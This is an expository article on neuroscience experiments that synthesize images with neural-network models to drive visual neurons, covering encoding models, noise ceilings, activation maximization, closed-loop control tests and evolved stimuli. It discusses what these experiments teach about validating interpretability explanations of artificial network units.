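# What neuroscience experiments with model-synthesized stimuli teach about validating interpretability claims

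## Recording neurons, modelling them and making images for them

Model-synthesized stimuli are images that an algorithm builds, using an artificial neural network, to produce a chosen response in a neuron. Since 2019 neuroscientists have shown such images to mice and monkeys to check whether neurons respond as the network predicts. Researchers in the neighbouring field of interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, apply the same technique to the networks themselves. They synthesize inputs that strongly activate a single unit, which can be one artificial neuron, a channel (a group of artificial neurons that apply the same filter at different places in an image) or a learned feature direction (a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons). From these inputs they develop an explanation, a claim about what the unit responds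 to or does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) write that the two fields share the challenge of understanding how mechanisms spread over many neurons give rise to complex behavior. Neuroscientists have had to work out how to fairly test a claim about one neuron, and their answers are relevant to testing claims about a unit in an artificial network.

### Visual areas and recorded signals

Most of the experiments concern the ventral visual pathway, the series of cortical areas with which primates recognize objects. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose posterior part is called PIT. Each neuron responds to a limited part of the visual field, its receptive field. In the usual description, given in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to edges of a certain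 orientation, many V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes over a larger area. V1 also has a compact mathematical description, the Gabor function, which looks like a striped patch that fades towards its rim. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) points out that no comparable framework exists for the higher areas, which is one reason researchers turned to deep networks there.

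Neurons communicate through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. An electrode next to a neuron detects them directly, and the experimenter counts the spikes in a short window after an image appears. The neuron's response is this count or the spike rate computed from it.

Calcium imaging records many more neurons at once, but its signal is slower and distorted. The animal's neurons carry a protein that fluoresces when calcium inside the cell rises, as it does when the cell fires, and a microscope records the fluorescence. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used both methods on matched populations in the motor cortex of mice performing the same task. Of 720 neurons recorded with electrodes, 31% changed their selectivity during a trial, compared with 5% of the 1,493 neurons in one imaged set.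 Algorithms that infer spikes from fluorescence removed at best about half of this difference. A model fitted to calcium data therefore predicts a processed fluorescence signal, which can differ from the spikes.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and works in people. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that it measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity that lags by a few seconds. The signal also pools large numbers of neurons. fMRI can show that an image drives a region, but *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of songbirds, concludes that it permits no inference about the selectivity of individual neurons.

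### Why no one can show a neuron every image

There are 256 to the power of 2,304 possible grayscale images of 64 by 36 pixels with 256 gray levels per pixel, a number with more than 5,500 digits. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), by Walker, Sinz and colleagues, used images of this size as input to a model of mouse V1. Each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. Each photograph appeared for half a second, followed by a blank screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the session took about an hour and a half. At that pace, showing the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection often used to train neural networks, would take about fifteen days without a break.

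Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, write that typical experiments show between 100 and 10,000 images. Using artificial units as stand-ins for neurons, they estimated that the best image in a sample of this size usually produces a much weaker response than the best image in all of ImageNet. An experimenter who relies on a hand-picked set is therefore likely to miss what drives the neuron most.

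### Encoding models

An encoding model is a way round this shortage. Researchers record responses to a few thousand images, fit a model to them, and then compute a predicted response for any other image. The usual design has two parts. A network shared by all the recorded neurons, the core, turns the image x into a list of features φ(x). Each neuron i then has its own readout, a set of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, which combines the features into a prediction:

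r̂ᵢ(x) = g(wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ)

Here g is a simple function that keeps the predicted response positive. Sharing the core matters because one neuron's responses to a few thousand images would hardly be enough to fit a deep network. Data from thousands of neurons together determine the core, and each neuron's own data only have to determine its readout. Walker and Sinz's model had a core with three convolutional layers, and each readout took its features from a single location in the image, which was also learned during fitting. Two small networks corrected for the mouse's eye position and for its running and pupil size. Other groups take the core from a network trained on another task, such as recognizing objects, and fit only the readout. Neuroscientists call an encoding model a digital twin when it is detailed enough to stand in for the recorded neurons in simulated experiments.

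Fitting means adjusting the weights until predicted and recorded responses agree. Walker and Sinz minimized r̂ − r log r̂, averaged over neurons, where r̂ is the predicted response and r the recorded one. This is smallest when r̂ equals r, and it suits spike-like data because it comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts. They adjusted the weights on 4,477 of the 5,000 photographs and used the other 523 to decide when to stop. Once the correlation between prediction and recording on those 523 had failed to rise for ten passes through the data, they went back to the best version so far.

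A flexible network can fit chance patterns in its training data, so accurate predictions on the training images are weak evidence for the model. The more important test is held-out prediction, which measures how well the model predicts responses to stimuli not used to fit it. In the mouse experiment, these stimuli were the 100 repeated photographs. The score is usually the correlation across images between predicted and recorded responses.

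### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response varies even when the same image returns, so a perfect model would still fall short of a correlation of 1. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, note that a correlation of 0.5 may come from an excellent model of noisy data or from a poor model of clean data. To tell these cases apart one needs the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. For responses averaged over n presentations of each image, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it as

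ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

where S is the variance of the true response from image to image and N the variance of the noise on a single presentation. Both have to come from repeated stimuli. Suppose that a neuron fires these numbers of spikes to four images, with two presentations of each:

| Image | First | Second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 14 | 12 |
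| D | 18 | 14 | 16 |

The four averages have a variance of 20. The two responses to each image differ by 4 spikes, which gives a noise variance of 8 for one presentation and 8/2 = 4 for the average of two. The signal variance is therefore 20 − 4 = 16, and the ceiling is √(16/20), or about 0.89. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.60 with the averages reaches about two-thirds of the ceiling. With ten presentations per image, the noise variance of the averages would drop to 0.8 and the ceiling would rise to about 0.98.

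A second common method correlates one half of the presentations with the other half. In the example that correlation is 0.71. A standard correction for the halved data raises it to 0.83, and the square root of that gives 0.91, close to the first estimate. According to Maier and colleagues, researchers often treat the split-half figure as the highest possible correlation, when it is the limit on the share of variance a model can explain. Omitting the square root makes the ceiling too low, so the model looks better than it is.

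Walker and Sinz used a third method, correlating each response with the average of the other responses to the same image. Maier and colleagues show that this estimate rises toward the true ceiling as the image is presented more times. They also show that the common estimates are too low if the response itself changes between presentations, for example because the image has become familiar. In such cases they advise reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling. They checked their mathematics on simulations and on fMRI and scalp recordings, but not on electrode recordings from single neurons.

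Even a score near the ceiling shows only that the model predicts responses well for images like those in the test set. Walker and Sinz remark that deep networks do not necessarily generalize well beyond the statistics of their training images. The score also doesn't show how the model works internally. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima and Beyeler, 2026) compared encoding models of mouse V1 that had the same training data but different architectures, and found that models with comparable scores could differ substantially in the tuning of their internal units. Synthesized stimuli are a harder test than more photographs would be, because they are optimized to produce extreme model outputs, where the recorded data constrain the model least.

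### Activation maximization

Activation maximization is the search for the input that makes a neuron or unit respond most. If f(x) is the response to image x, the task is to

find the x that maximizes f(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty on images that the researcher wants to avoid, such as very rough or very high-contrast ones. The standard method is gradient ascent. The search starts from a random image and computes, for every pixel, how much f would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes together form the gradient. The search then moves all pixels a small step in the direction that raises f and lowers R, and repeats:

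new x = x + ε₁ · ∂f/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this procedure resembles training a network, except that the weights stay frozen and the input changes. The search may end at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

In an artificial network, one backward calculation gives the slopes for all the pixels, because every connection and weight is known. Experimenters can't do this calculation for a brain, as Xiao and Kreiman stress, because they don't know its connections or their strengths. Measuring the slopes one pixel at a time is impractical. For a 64-by-36 image, each step would take 2,304 presentations, which is more than half an hour at the pace of the mouse experiment, before any repeats to average out the noise.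 One alternative is to fit an encoding model and climb the model's gradient, as Walker and Sinz did for mouse V1. This produces the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI, which is the image that the model predicts will drive the neuron most under set limits such as contrast. Another is to work without gradients and use the neuron's recorded responses to choose which images to vary next, as experiments with evolved images do.

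Without the penalty R, the search often ends in what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call rubbish examples. They maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier, and obtained a fine-grained noise pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. To prevent this, researchers impose an image prior, a restriction on which images the search can reach. The prior may be a simple preference for smoothness. Walker and Sinz blurred the image after every step, filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and averaged the gradient over four separately trained copies of their model.

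A stronger prior uses a generator, a network G that turns a short code z into an image and whose training makes its outputs resemble photographs. The search then runs over codes:

find the z that maximizes f(G(z)) − R(z)

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues describe makes an image from a code of 4,096 numbers. A small change to the code alters the whole picture coherently, whereas changing pixels directly would add speckle. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that the generator did not work equally well as a prior for networks of different architectures. Any image found this way reflects both the neuron and the generator, and looking at the image does not reveal how much each contributed.

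Neuroscientists were searching for effective stimuli long before these tools existed. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried out a series of images while recording from a cat's visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly in response to an edge at a certain orientation. For decades others worked in the same way, guessing a neuron's selectivity from hand-picked stimuli and then testing the guess with new ones. From 2008 some groups automated part of the guessing with a genetic algorithm, which varied and recombined the shapes that had drawn the strongest responses, within a family of shapes defined by a set of parameters. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues at the University of Montreal applied the same search to artificial networks and stated it as an optimization problem. Their method became known in interpretability as feature visualization, and ten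 years later neuroscientists used it in the experiments with synthesized images.

### What each field puts to the test

The two fields share the technique, but the network has a different role in each. A neuroscientist is trying to understand the neuron and uses the network f as a model of it. The model produces an image and predicts the neuron's response, and if the recording from the animal contradicts that prediction, the model is wrong. An interpretability researcher is trying to understand the network itself. The value f(x) is then a fact about the unit, which anyone with access to the network can read off, usually without noise. The explanation of the unit can still be wrong, for instance the claim that it responds to bell peppers. The explanation therefore corresponds to the encoding model, and the unit to the neuron.

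A strong activation when a synthesized image is fed back into the same network therefore doesn't test an explanation of the unit. It confirms only that the optimizer worked, because the search selected the image for its high f(x). The noise pattern for "bell pepper" passes this check as well as any picture of a pepper would. To test the explanation, a researcher has to use it to predict the unit's activations on inputs that had no part in forming it, and compare the predictions with the actual activations. Neuroscientists would make the same mistake if they scored an MEI on the encoding model that produced it, so Walker and Sinz write that predictions from such models "require experimental verification".

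Recent work combines the two kinds of test, which makes them easy to confuse. Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through digital twins of 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons from macaque monkeys. For each neuron, a language model used captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest to write a short description of what drives or suppresses the neuron. An image generator made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's responses to them. Pictures made from the activating descriptions raised the predicted responses of 96.1% of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10%. This method avoids circularity because the pictures were generated from the words rather than by following the twin's gradient, though their position, size and orientation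 were fitted to each neuron's receptive field. Because the responses came from the twin, the result supports the descriptions as explanations of a network. Whether they also hold for the monkeys' neurons depends on how well the twin predicts those neurons' responses to this new kind of picture.

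## The case that predicting and driving a neuron validates a model of it

Researchers can test a digital twin's predictions for a new kind of picture by showing the pictures to the animal. In a closed-loop test, they use an encoding model to compute images, present them to the neurons that supplied the model's data, and compare the responses with the predictions. Some neuroscientists regard success in this test as strong validation, because few wrong models would both predict responses to images unlike any in their training data and let experimenters set a neuron's activity at will.

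### Why synthesized images make a hard test

Testing rival models on photographs does little to separate them. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang et al., 2025) reports that recent surveys found hundreds of networks whose correlation scores for predicting high-level visual cortex were within 0.1 of each other, despite major differences in architecture and training. Models that make similar predictions for photographs may still make different predictions for a synthesized image, and the neuron's response to that image can show which of them is wrong.

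Optimization also tends to expose a model's errors. If the search can reach images whose effect the model greatly overestimates, it tends to end at one of them. The neuron then responds weakly, which is evidence against the model.

A short calculation shows what a model needs in order to pass. Suppose that for every image x within reach of the search, the predicted response r̂(x) differs from the true response r(x) by at most ε. Let x* be the image with the highest predicted response, and x° the image that really drives the neuron most. Then

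r(x*) ≥ r̂(x*) − ε ≥ r̂(x°) − ε ≥ r(x°) − 2ε

If the model's prediction is never off by more than ε, the response to the image it ranks highest will be within 2ε of the best possible response. For example, if the error never exceeds 1 spike and the best possible response is 20 spikes, the model's image will draw at least 18. This guarantee requires a small error on every image the search could produce, which a held-out score on photographs can't establish.

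Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, state as a general principle that "once a model reliably predicts a system, it can also control the system". They compare this to physics, where quantum mechanics prepared the way for nuclear physics and eventually for reactors that control subatomic processes. Their evidence from neuroscience is the 2019 mouse and monkey experiments and a later experiment on the human language network.

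The principle is part of a larger proposal about when a model of the brain is good enough. Feather and colleagues would choose a distance measure and use it to compare animals' responses with one another and with the model's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of distances, so that it differs from an animal no more than another animal does. They require a complete model of the brain to pass the same test on behavior. They acknowledge that many models may pass if there is too little data. On common tests of primate IT, predictions already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals, which they take as a reason to look for harder tests. Tests with synthesized images are one candidate.

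### The mouse experiment

Walker and Sinz called their version of the closed-loop test an inception loop. On the first day, five awake mice with their heads held in place looked at the 5,000 photographs and the 100 repeated test images while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each animal. Overnight, the researchers fitted the deep encoding model to the recordings. They also fitted a linear-nonlinear model, which had the same design but no nonlinear steps in its core, so it computed a weighted sum of the pixels and passed it through a fixed output function. They then chose 150 neurons in each mouse and computed an MEI for each neuron.

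The choice of neurons affects how far the results generalize. The researchers considered only neurons in the top half for reliability and the top 30% for predictability under both models. After they also removed neurons that lay too close together, 206 to 346 candidates remained per mouse. From these they chose the 150 for which the deep model most outperformed the linear-nonlinear model. The later results therefore describe neurons that the deep model already predicted well and that were most likely to show a difference between the two models.

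To find the same 750 cells on the following days, the researchers matched each imaging session to a detailed three-dimensional scan of the tissue. They confirmed the matches by checking that each cell responded to a set of repeated photographs as it had before. They also centered the screen on the neurons' receptive fields. In each session, they showed the mouse all 150 of its neurons' MEIs 20 times in random order, together with the control images. This exposed each neuron to its own MEI and to the 149 that the model had produced for other neurons.

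The deep model's predictions for the 100 test photographs reached 77.8% of the achievable performance, averaged over all recorded neurons. For a neuron with a noise ceiling of 0.50, that is a correlation of about 0.39. For the 750 chosen neurons, predicted and recorded responses to the 150 MEIs shown to each neuron had an average correlation of 0.68, with 0.89 for one example neuron. These results don't show whether the model did better or worse on synthesized images than on photographs, because 0.68 is a raw correlation with single presentations and 77.8% is a percentage of a ceiling.

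The 0.68 matters because it includes the images meant for other neurons. If images full of strong edges excited most of V1, a model that had learned only this could produce an effective stimulus for almost any cell, but it could not predict which of 150 effective-looking images would leave a given cell silent. In the recordings, few of the images raised a given neuron's activity above its baseline, and MEIs consistently produced higher activity in their target neurons.

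The MEIs also contradicted the standard account of V1. Many contained sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures or curved strokes instead of the striped patches of a Gabor function. Searches from different random starting images produced much the same MEIs. Supporters of this view consider this better evidence than another high accuracy score, because the model led to a claim that contradicted the textbook account and that experimenters could then check in the animal.

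### What each control image rules out

A strong response to an MEI is hard to interpret on its own, because the neuron might respond equally well to any patch of the right size in the right place. Walker and Sinz therefore compared each MEI with four other images, each representing a simpler explanation of what the neuron does.

| Control image | Simpler explanation | Neurons | Higher average response to MEI | Significantly higher to MEI | Significantly higher to control |
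|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | The neuron sums pixels with fixed weights | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | The neuron detects striped patches, as in the textbook | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | Photographs contain equally good stimuli | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph containing that patch | The natural patch lost because its surroundings were missing | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

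A linear-nonlinear model predicts that a neuron will respond most strongly to its linear receptive field. The model's response to an image x rises with w · x, the sum of each pixel's value times its weight in w. Among images of equal contrast, this sum is largest when x has the same pattern as w. Apart from noise, a neuron that worked this way could not respond more to an MEI than to its linear receptive field. Most of the 750 neurons did respond more to the MEI, although the difference was significant in fewer than a third of them.

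This argument depends on the images having equal contrast. Doubling an image's contrast doubles w · x, so a pattern that scores 0.6 when a perfect match scores 1.0 would score 1.2 at twice the contrast. A search with no limit on contrast will raise it, and the resulting image might then score higher than the control without containing a better pattern. Walker and Sinz removed this advantage by giving the MEIs and receptive fields the same average brightness and the same root-mean-square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values. They matched the Gabor patterns and natural patches in the same way.

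The Gabor control also addresses a nonlinear explanation. The energy model is a long-standing account of V1 cells that respond to an edge whichever side is bright. It squares the outputs of two Gabor filters and adds them, and the stimulus that drives such a cell best is still a Gabor pattern. Walker and Sinz varied the Gabor's position, width, orientation, stripe spacing and phase, and picked the combination with the highest predicted response. This control gave the clearest result of the four, with 93 neurons responding significantly more to the MEI and 2 to the Gabor.

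To find the natural patches, the researchers searched 5,000 photographs that they had not used in any earlier experiment. They cut each photograph down to the area that the MEI occupied, so that size and location could not explain a difference. The best patches closely resembled the MEIs, which suggests that the unfamiliar shapes in the MEIs are common in natural scenes. But such patches were rare for any one neuron. The model predicted that only about 80 of the 5,000 photographs (1.6%) would produce more than half of the MEI's effect, and about two would produce more than three-quarters.

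Cutting out a patch removes its surroundings, which might have strengthened the response. But the full photograph that supplied the best patch also excited most neurons less than the MEI did. Because that photograph was chosen for its patch, a search over uncut photographs might have found a stronger one.

The neurons that preferred a control image to the model's supposed most exciting input show where the model failed. With the threshold that Walker and Sinz used, chance alone would make about 19 of 750 neurons, or 4 of 150, appear to prefer the control even if the two images were equally effective. The 10 neurons that preferred the linear receptive field and the 2 that preferred the Gabor are no more than chance would produce. But 11 neurons preferred the natural patch and 11 preferred the full photograph, each nearly three times the expected number. Some of these cells probably did respond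 more strongly to a photograph than to the model's image.

The comparisons are less independent than they appear from the counts, for two reasons. First, the deep model selected the Gabor patterns and natural patches. If it underestimated the neurons' responses to such images, it could have missed more effective ones, which would make its own MEIs look better by comparison. Second, all the comparisons except the one with the linear receptive field come from single sessions with one mouse, so although they cover 150 neurons, they provide little evidence about differences between animals.

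### Why an MEI is not a linear filter

Walker and Sinz tested whether a neuron responds to an image according to how well the image matches its MEI, as if the MEI were a template. They used each MEI as a filter, multiplying it pixel by pixel with the 100 test photographs to predict the neuron's responses. The linear receptive fields predicted the responses better, even though the MEIs drove the neurons better.

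An invented neuron shows how both can be true. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of two patterns in an image, and let the response above baseline be

r = x₁ + 3x₂²

Because x₂ is squared, the neuron responds equally to the second pattern and to its photographic negative. We assume that x₁ and x₂ vary independently across many images, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An increase in x₂ then lowers the response as often as it raises it, so the best linear filter consists of the first pattern alone. At a fixed contrast of x₁² + x₂² = 1, an image of the first pattern alone gives a response of 1. The best image has x₁ ≈ 0.17 and x₂ ≈ 0.99, and gives a response of about 3.1. But when this image is used as a filter, its output barely correlates with the neuron's responses (about 0.04, compared with 0.23 for the best linear filter).

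The linear filter summarizes how the response changes on average over many images, while the MEI is the single image at which the response peaks. Walker and Sinz found another sign that the difference lies in nonlinear processing. When they fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the deep model's predictions instead of the recordings, the receptive fields were virtually identical to those from the real neurons. The deep model had therefore captured the same linear part of the neurons' behavior as the simpler model, and the extra drive of the MEIs came from what the simpler model leaves out. An MEI also doesn't show which images suppress a neuron, and *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes V4 cells for which those images form a consistent pattern of their own.

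### Driving sites in monkey V4

Earlier in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published a closed-loop experiment on macaque monkeys. They recorded spikes in V4 with implanted electrodes, each of which may pick up several neighbouring neurons, so they aimed to control recording sites instead of isolated cells. Unlike the mouse model, theirs began as a network trained to recognize objects using more than a million labelled photographs. They then related the network's units to the V4 sites by comparing responses to the same images. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they did this for groups of 5 to 40 neurons at a time.

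In the first task, called stretching, the researchers tried to push a chosen site's activity as far as possible beyond its usual range, whatever happened at the other sites. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells* reports that, in three monkeys, synthesized images drew more spikes at 40 of 59 sites than any picture of a real object had. The typical response was 39% above the site's maximum for real-world images. The synthesized images also did better than patterns that earlier researchers had designed by hand to excite neurons in this pathway. A model that had only memorized its training data could not have found such images, because the responses lay outside the range of that data.

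The second task was to drive one site, which the team called the "one hot neuron" (McGovern Institute, *Algorithms of intelligence*, 2019), while keeping the others quiet. This is harder than stretching because many changes that excite one site, such as higher contrast, also excite its neighbours, so the search has to find features that excite only the target. At 25 of 33 sites, the synthesized images isolated the activity significantly better than real-world images did. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the control extended to sites with overlapping receptive fields, which the researchers could not have achieved merely by placing a pattern where only one site would respond to it.

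Outside researchers treated this as evidence about the model as well as a technical feat. Ed Connor, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies shape perception, told Science News that the result "nails it in a way that will convince skeptics, including myself". Aaron Batista, a bioengineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told MIT News that it was perhaps the strongest validation so far of using artificial networks to understand real ones. The mouse experiment also makes a technical accident less likely, because the two groups studied different species and visual areas, recorded different signals and built their models differently, yet both drove neurons harder than natural images did.

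The same experiment shows that an imperfect model can still succeed at control. MIT News reports that the models were about 54% accurate in predicting V4 responses to the synthesized images, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. To raise a site's activity, a model only has to lead the search to images with strong effects, not predict how strong each effect will be. Stretching therefore confirms that the model can identify changes to an image that raise activity, but it is weaker evidence that the model accurately predicts the resulting response. Bashivan and his colleagues described their control as "not yet perfect" and expected better models to improve it. Later work has pursued both prediction and control. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* presents a model of mouse visual cortex that was trained on natural videos and accurately predicted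 responses to noise patterns and static images. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) addresses control of populations higher in the visual pathway.

### Whether good prediction brings control

If Feather and colleagues are right that reliable prediction brings control, two models that predict neurons equally well should control them equally well. Prince and colleagues tested this in the face-selective regions of IT in two macaques. They compared encoding models built on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. One version had ordinary training, while the other had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even when they have been slightly altered to mislead it. The two encoding models were fitted to responses to 800 photographs and predicted responses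 to new photographs about equally well.

The researchers then tested whether each model could be used to control a site's response in graded steps. They used the model to alter each of ten photographs in 11 steps, intended to move the response from below its original level to above it. They did this for the five most reliable sites and showed the images to the monkey the next day. If the model is right, the recorded responses should rise with the predicted ones. The average correlation between the two was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The team also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other suppression, and only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

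Five sites per animal is a small sample, but a larger experiment had similar results. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques and encoding models built on ten networks. Nearly all the models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, yet the images they produced differed substantially. The models built on adversarially trained networks were the ones whose images consistently changed neurons' responses as intended. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, write that strong predictive performance "does not ensure controllability". This may be because, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports, most of the leading models change their predictions sharply when an image is altered too slightly for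 a person to notice. A search that follows the gradient of such a model can raise the predicted response through changes that have no effect on the neuron.

These results refute the principle if "reliably predicts" means a high score on photographs, but not if it means accurate prediction on every image the search can reach, as the calculation with ε requires. Nobody can establish the latter from photographs alone. The results mostly support the validation argument, because control separated models that held-out prediction could not, as one would expect of a harder test. A claim of validation should therefore rest on the closed-loop result, not on a high score on photographs. The weaker model still achieved a correlation of 0.470, so partial control is compatible with a model that relies on the wrong features. Prince and colleagues had the impression that the weaker model depended on local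 textures such as hair and fur, while the better model emphasized the contours of faces.

### What the view concedes

Supporters of this view don't claim that controlling a neuron shows that a model is true. Feather and colleagues write that science can only rule models out and identify the one most consistent with the measurements so far. An untested rival model might produce equally effective images in a different way.

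They also accept that an experimenter can control a neuron without understanding the model used to do it. When MIT News raised the debate over whether such networks provide understanding of the visual system, DiCarlo replied that they are useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". The mouse experiment is an example, since Walker and Sinz call their own model a black box. They could compute an MEI for any neuron it covered, but the procedure did not explain in words why that image was best.

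How serious this concession is depends on what one expects of an explanation. In *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, Kar and DiCarlo (2024) would count any model that accurately predicts how primates recognize objects, for any image, as a potential causal understanding of that ability. They don't oppose others' view that such a model is necessary but not sufficient, only the claim that it is unnecessary. But for an understanding of mechanisms, even a program that matched people's reports perfectly would not satisfy them unless its parts also corresponded to parts of the brain and behaved like them.

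Feather and colleagues are warier of demanding interpretability, which they call subjective. Models built from easily understood features, such as Gabor functions for macaque V1, have repeatedly failed to predict neural activity on a large scale. They suggest finding an accurate network first and then looking for explanations inside it, because researchers can access every computation in a network but very few in a brain.

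Interpretability research begins at that second step, where the neuroscientists' test is much weaker because an exact copy of an artificial network would pass any test of prediction and control without explaining any of the network's units.

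## The case for letting the neuron guide the search itself

A closed-loop test can expose an encoding model that overrates an image, but it can miss one that underrates an image. The search skips images the model underrates, so the animal never sees them, and the model can pass the test even though a much better stimulus exists. Some neuroscientists therefore leave the model out and use the neuron's recorded firing to choose which images to try next.

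### A model that underrated the best images

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) looked for both kinds of error in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They showed a neuron in PIT about 2,500 natural images and 244 images evolved in a search guided by the neuron's firing, and they showed each image at least ten times. Their encoding model predicted the neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet. After they fitted the model to half of the natural images, it could predict responses to the other half, but it underestimated the neuron's firing to the evolved images. They got the same result with a second neuron and with other layers of the network.

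The researchers then compared the two ways of making images at two recording sites in one monkey. In four sessions they used the recorded firing to evolve images and also recorded responses to natural images. They fitted encoding models to those responses and synthesized images from the models by gradient ascent, sometimes on the pixels and sometimes on a generator's code. In a fifth session they showed 1,418 natural, evolved and model-synthesized images, 25 to 36 times each. The evolved images made the sites fire significantly more than the models' images did. The models had predicted too much firing for their own images and too little for the evolved ones.

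The earlier calculation allowed for both of these errors. It guaranteed a response within 2ε of the best possible one because the model could overpredict the response to its chosen image by up to ε and underpredict the response to the best image by up to ε. A closed-loop test of the model's images alone would have revealed only the overprediction.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, however. They were simple readouts from a network trained to classify objects, and they were fitted only to natural images, whereas the evolutionary search received feedback on thousands of synthetic ones. Results from two sites in one animal show that such blind spots occur, but not how common they are in better models. Fitting a model to the responses collected during a search would remove part of this disadvantage. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) recommends combining the approaches in some way,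 because a fitted model can evaluate unlimited images, while direct recording avoids the risk that the model extrapolates badly.

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't remove this risk if a model supplies the scores. *NEvo* (2026) evolves videos for regions of the human visual cortex but ranks them by predicted brain responses. The paper says that brain imaging is still needed to test whether the videos produce those responses.

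### How the search works

Ponce and his colleagues named their method XDREAM, for "extending DeepDream with real-time evolution for activity maximization" (DeepDream is an early feature visualization program). It combines a genetic algorithm with the generator described earlier, which takes codes of 4,096 numbers as input.

The search begins with 40 codes that produce blurry gray textures. The monkey keeps its eyes on a small spot while each image appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. An image's score is the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus its rate during the first 60 milliseconds.

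The ten codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm fills the other 30 places with new codes, each made from two parents in the current generation. The probability of choosing code i as a parent is

pᵢ = exp(0.5 zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the score of image i exceeds the generation's average. An image two standard deviations above the average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. This is mild selection, which keeps some variety in the population. One parent contributes 75% of the new code and the other 25%. Each number in the code then has a one-in-four chance of mutating, when the algorithm adds a random amount to it.

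The cycle repeats for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours. That makes 10,000 presentations of about 7,500 different images, since the ten survivors of each generation appear again in the next. Repeating them reduces the effect of noise, since an image that scored well only because the neuron happened to fire a few extra spikes will probably score lower the next time and lose its place.

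Each generation also included 40 presentations of reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings. If the neuron had become more excitable during the session, its responses to these images would have risen too.

### Checks on units with a known best stimulus

When a search on a real neuron ends, nobody knows whether a better image exists. Ponce and his colleagues therefore first tried the method on artificial units, using only their activations and not the network's weights. A unit in CaffeNet's first layer computes a weighted sum over a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, so its best stimulus can be calculated from the weights. Every color value should be at its maximum where the weight is positive and at its minimum where it is negative. The evolved images resembled these known solutions. They also built dummy neurons that responded more strongly the closer an image came to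 a chosen target, and the search found images similar to the targets.

Units in the last layer have category labels, which give a looser check. For the "honeycomb" unit, the evolved image produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best of more than 1.4 million photographs. In all four layers the researchers tested, evolved images often activated units more strongly than any photograph did.

Real neurons are noisy, so Xiao and Kreiman added noise to artificial units. They treated each activation as the average rate of a random process, scaled so that a good image would produce about 20 spikes. In four of the five layers tested, the genetic algorithm still found better images than random sampling of photographs did. An algorithm that instead estimated the gradient from small changes to the code did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer and often failed to find good images.

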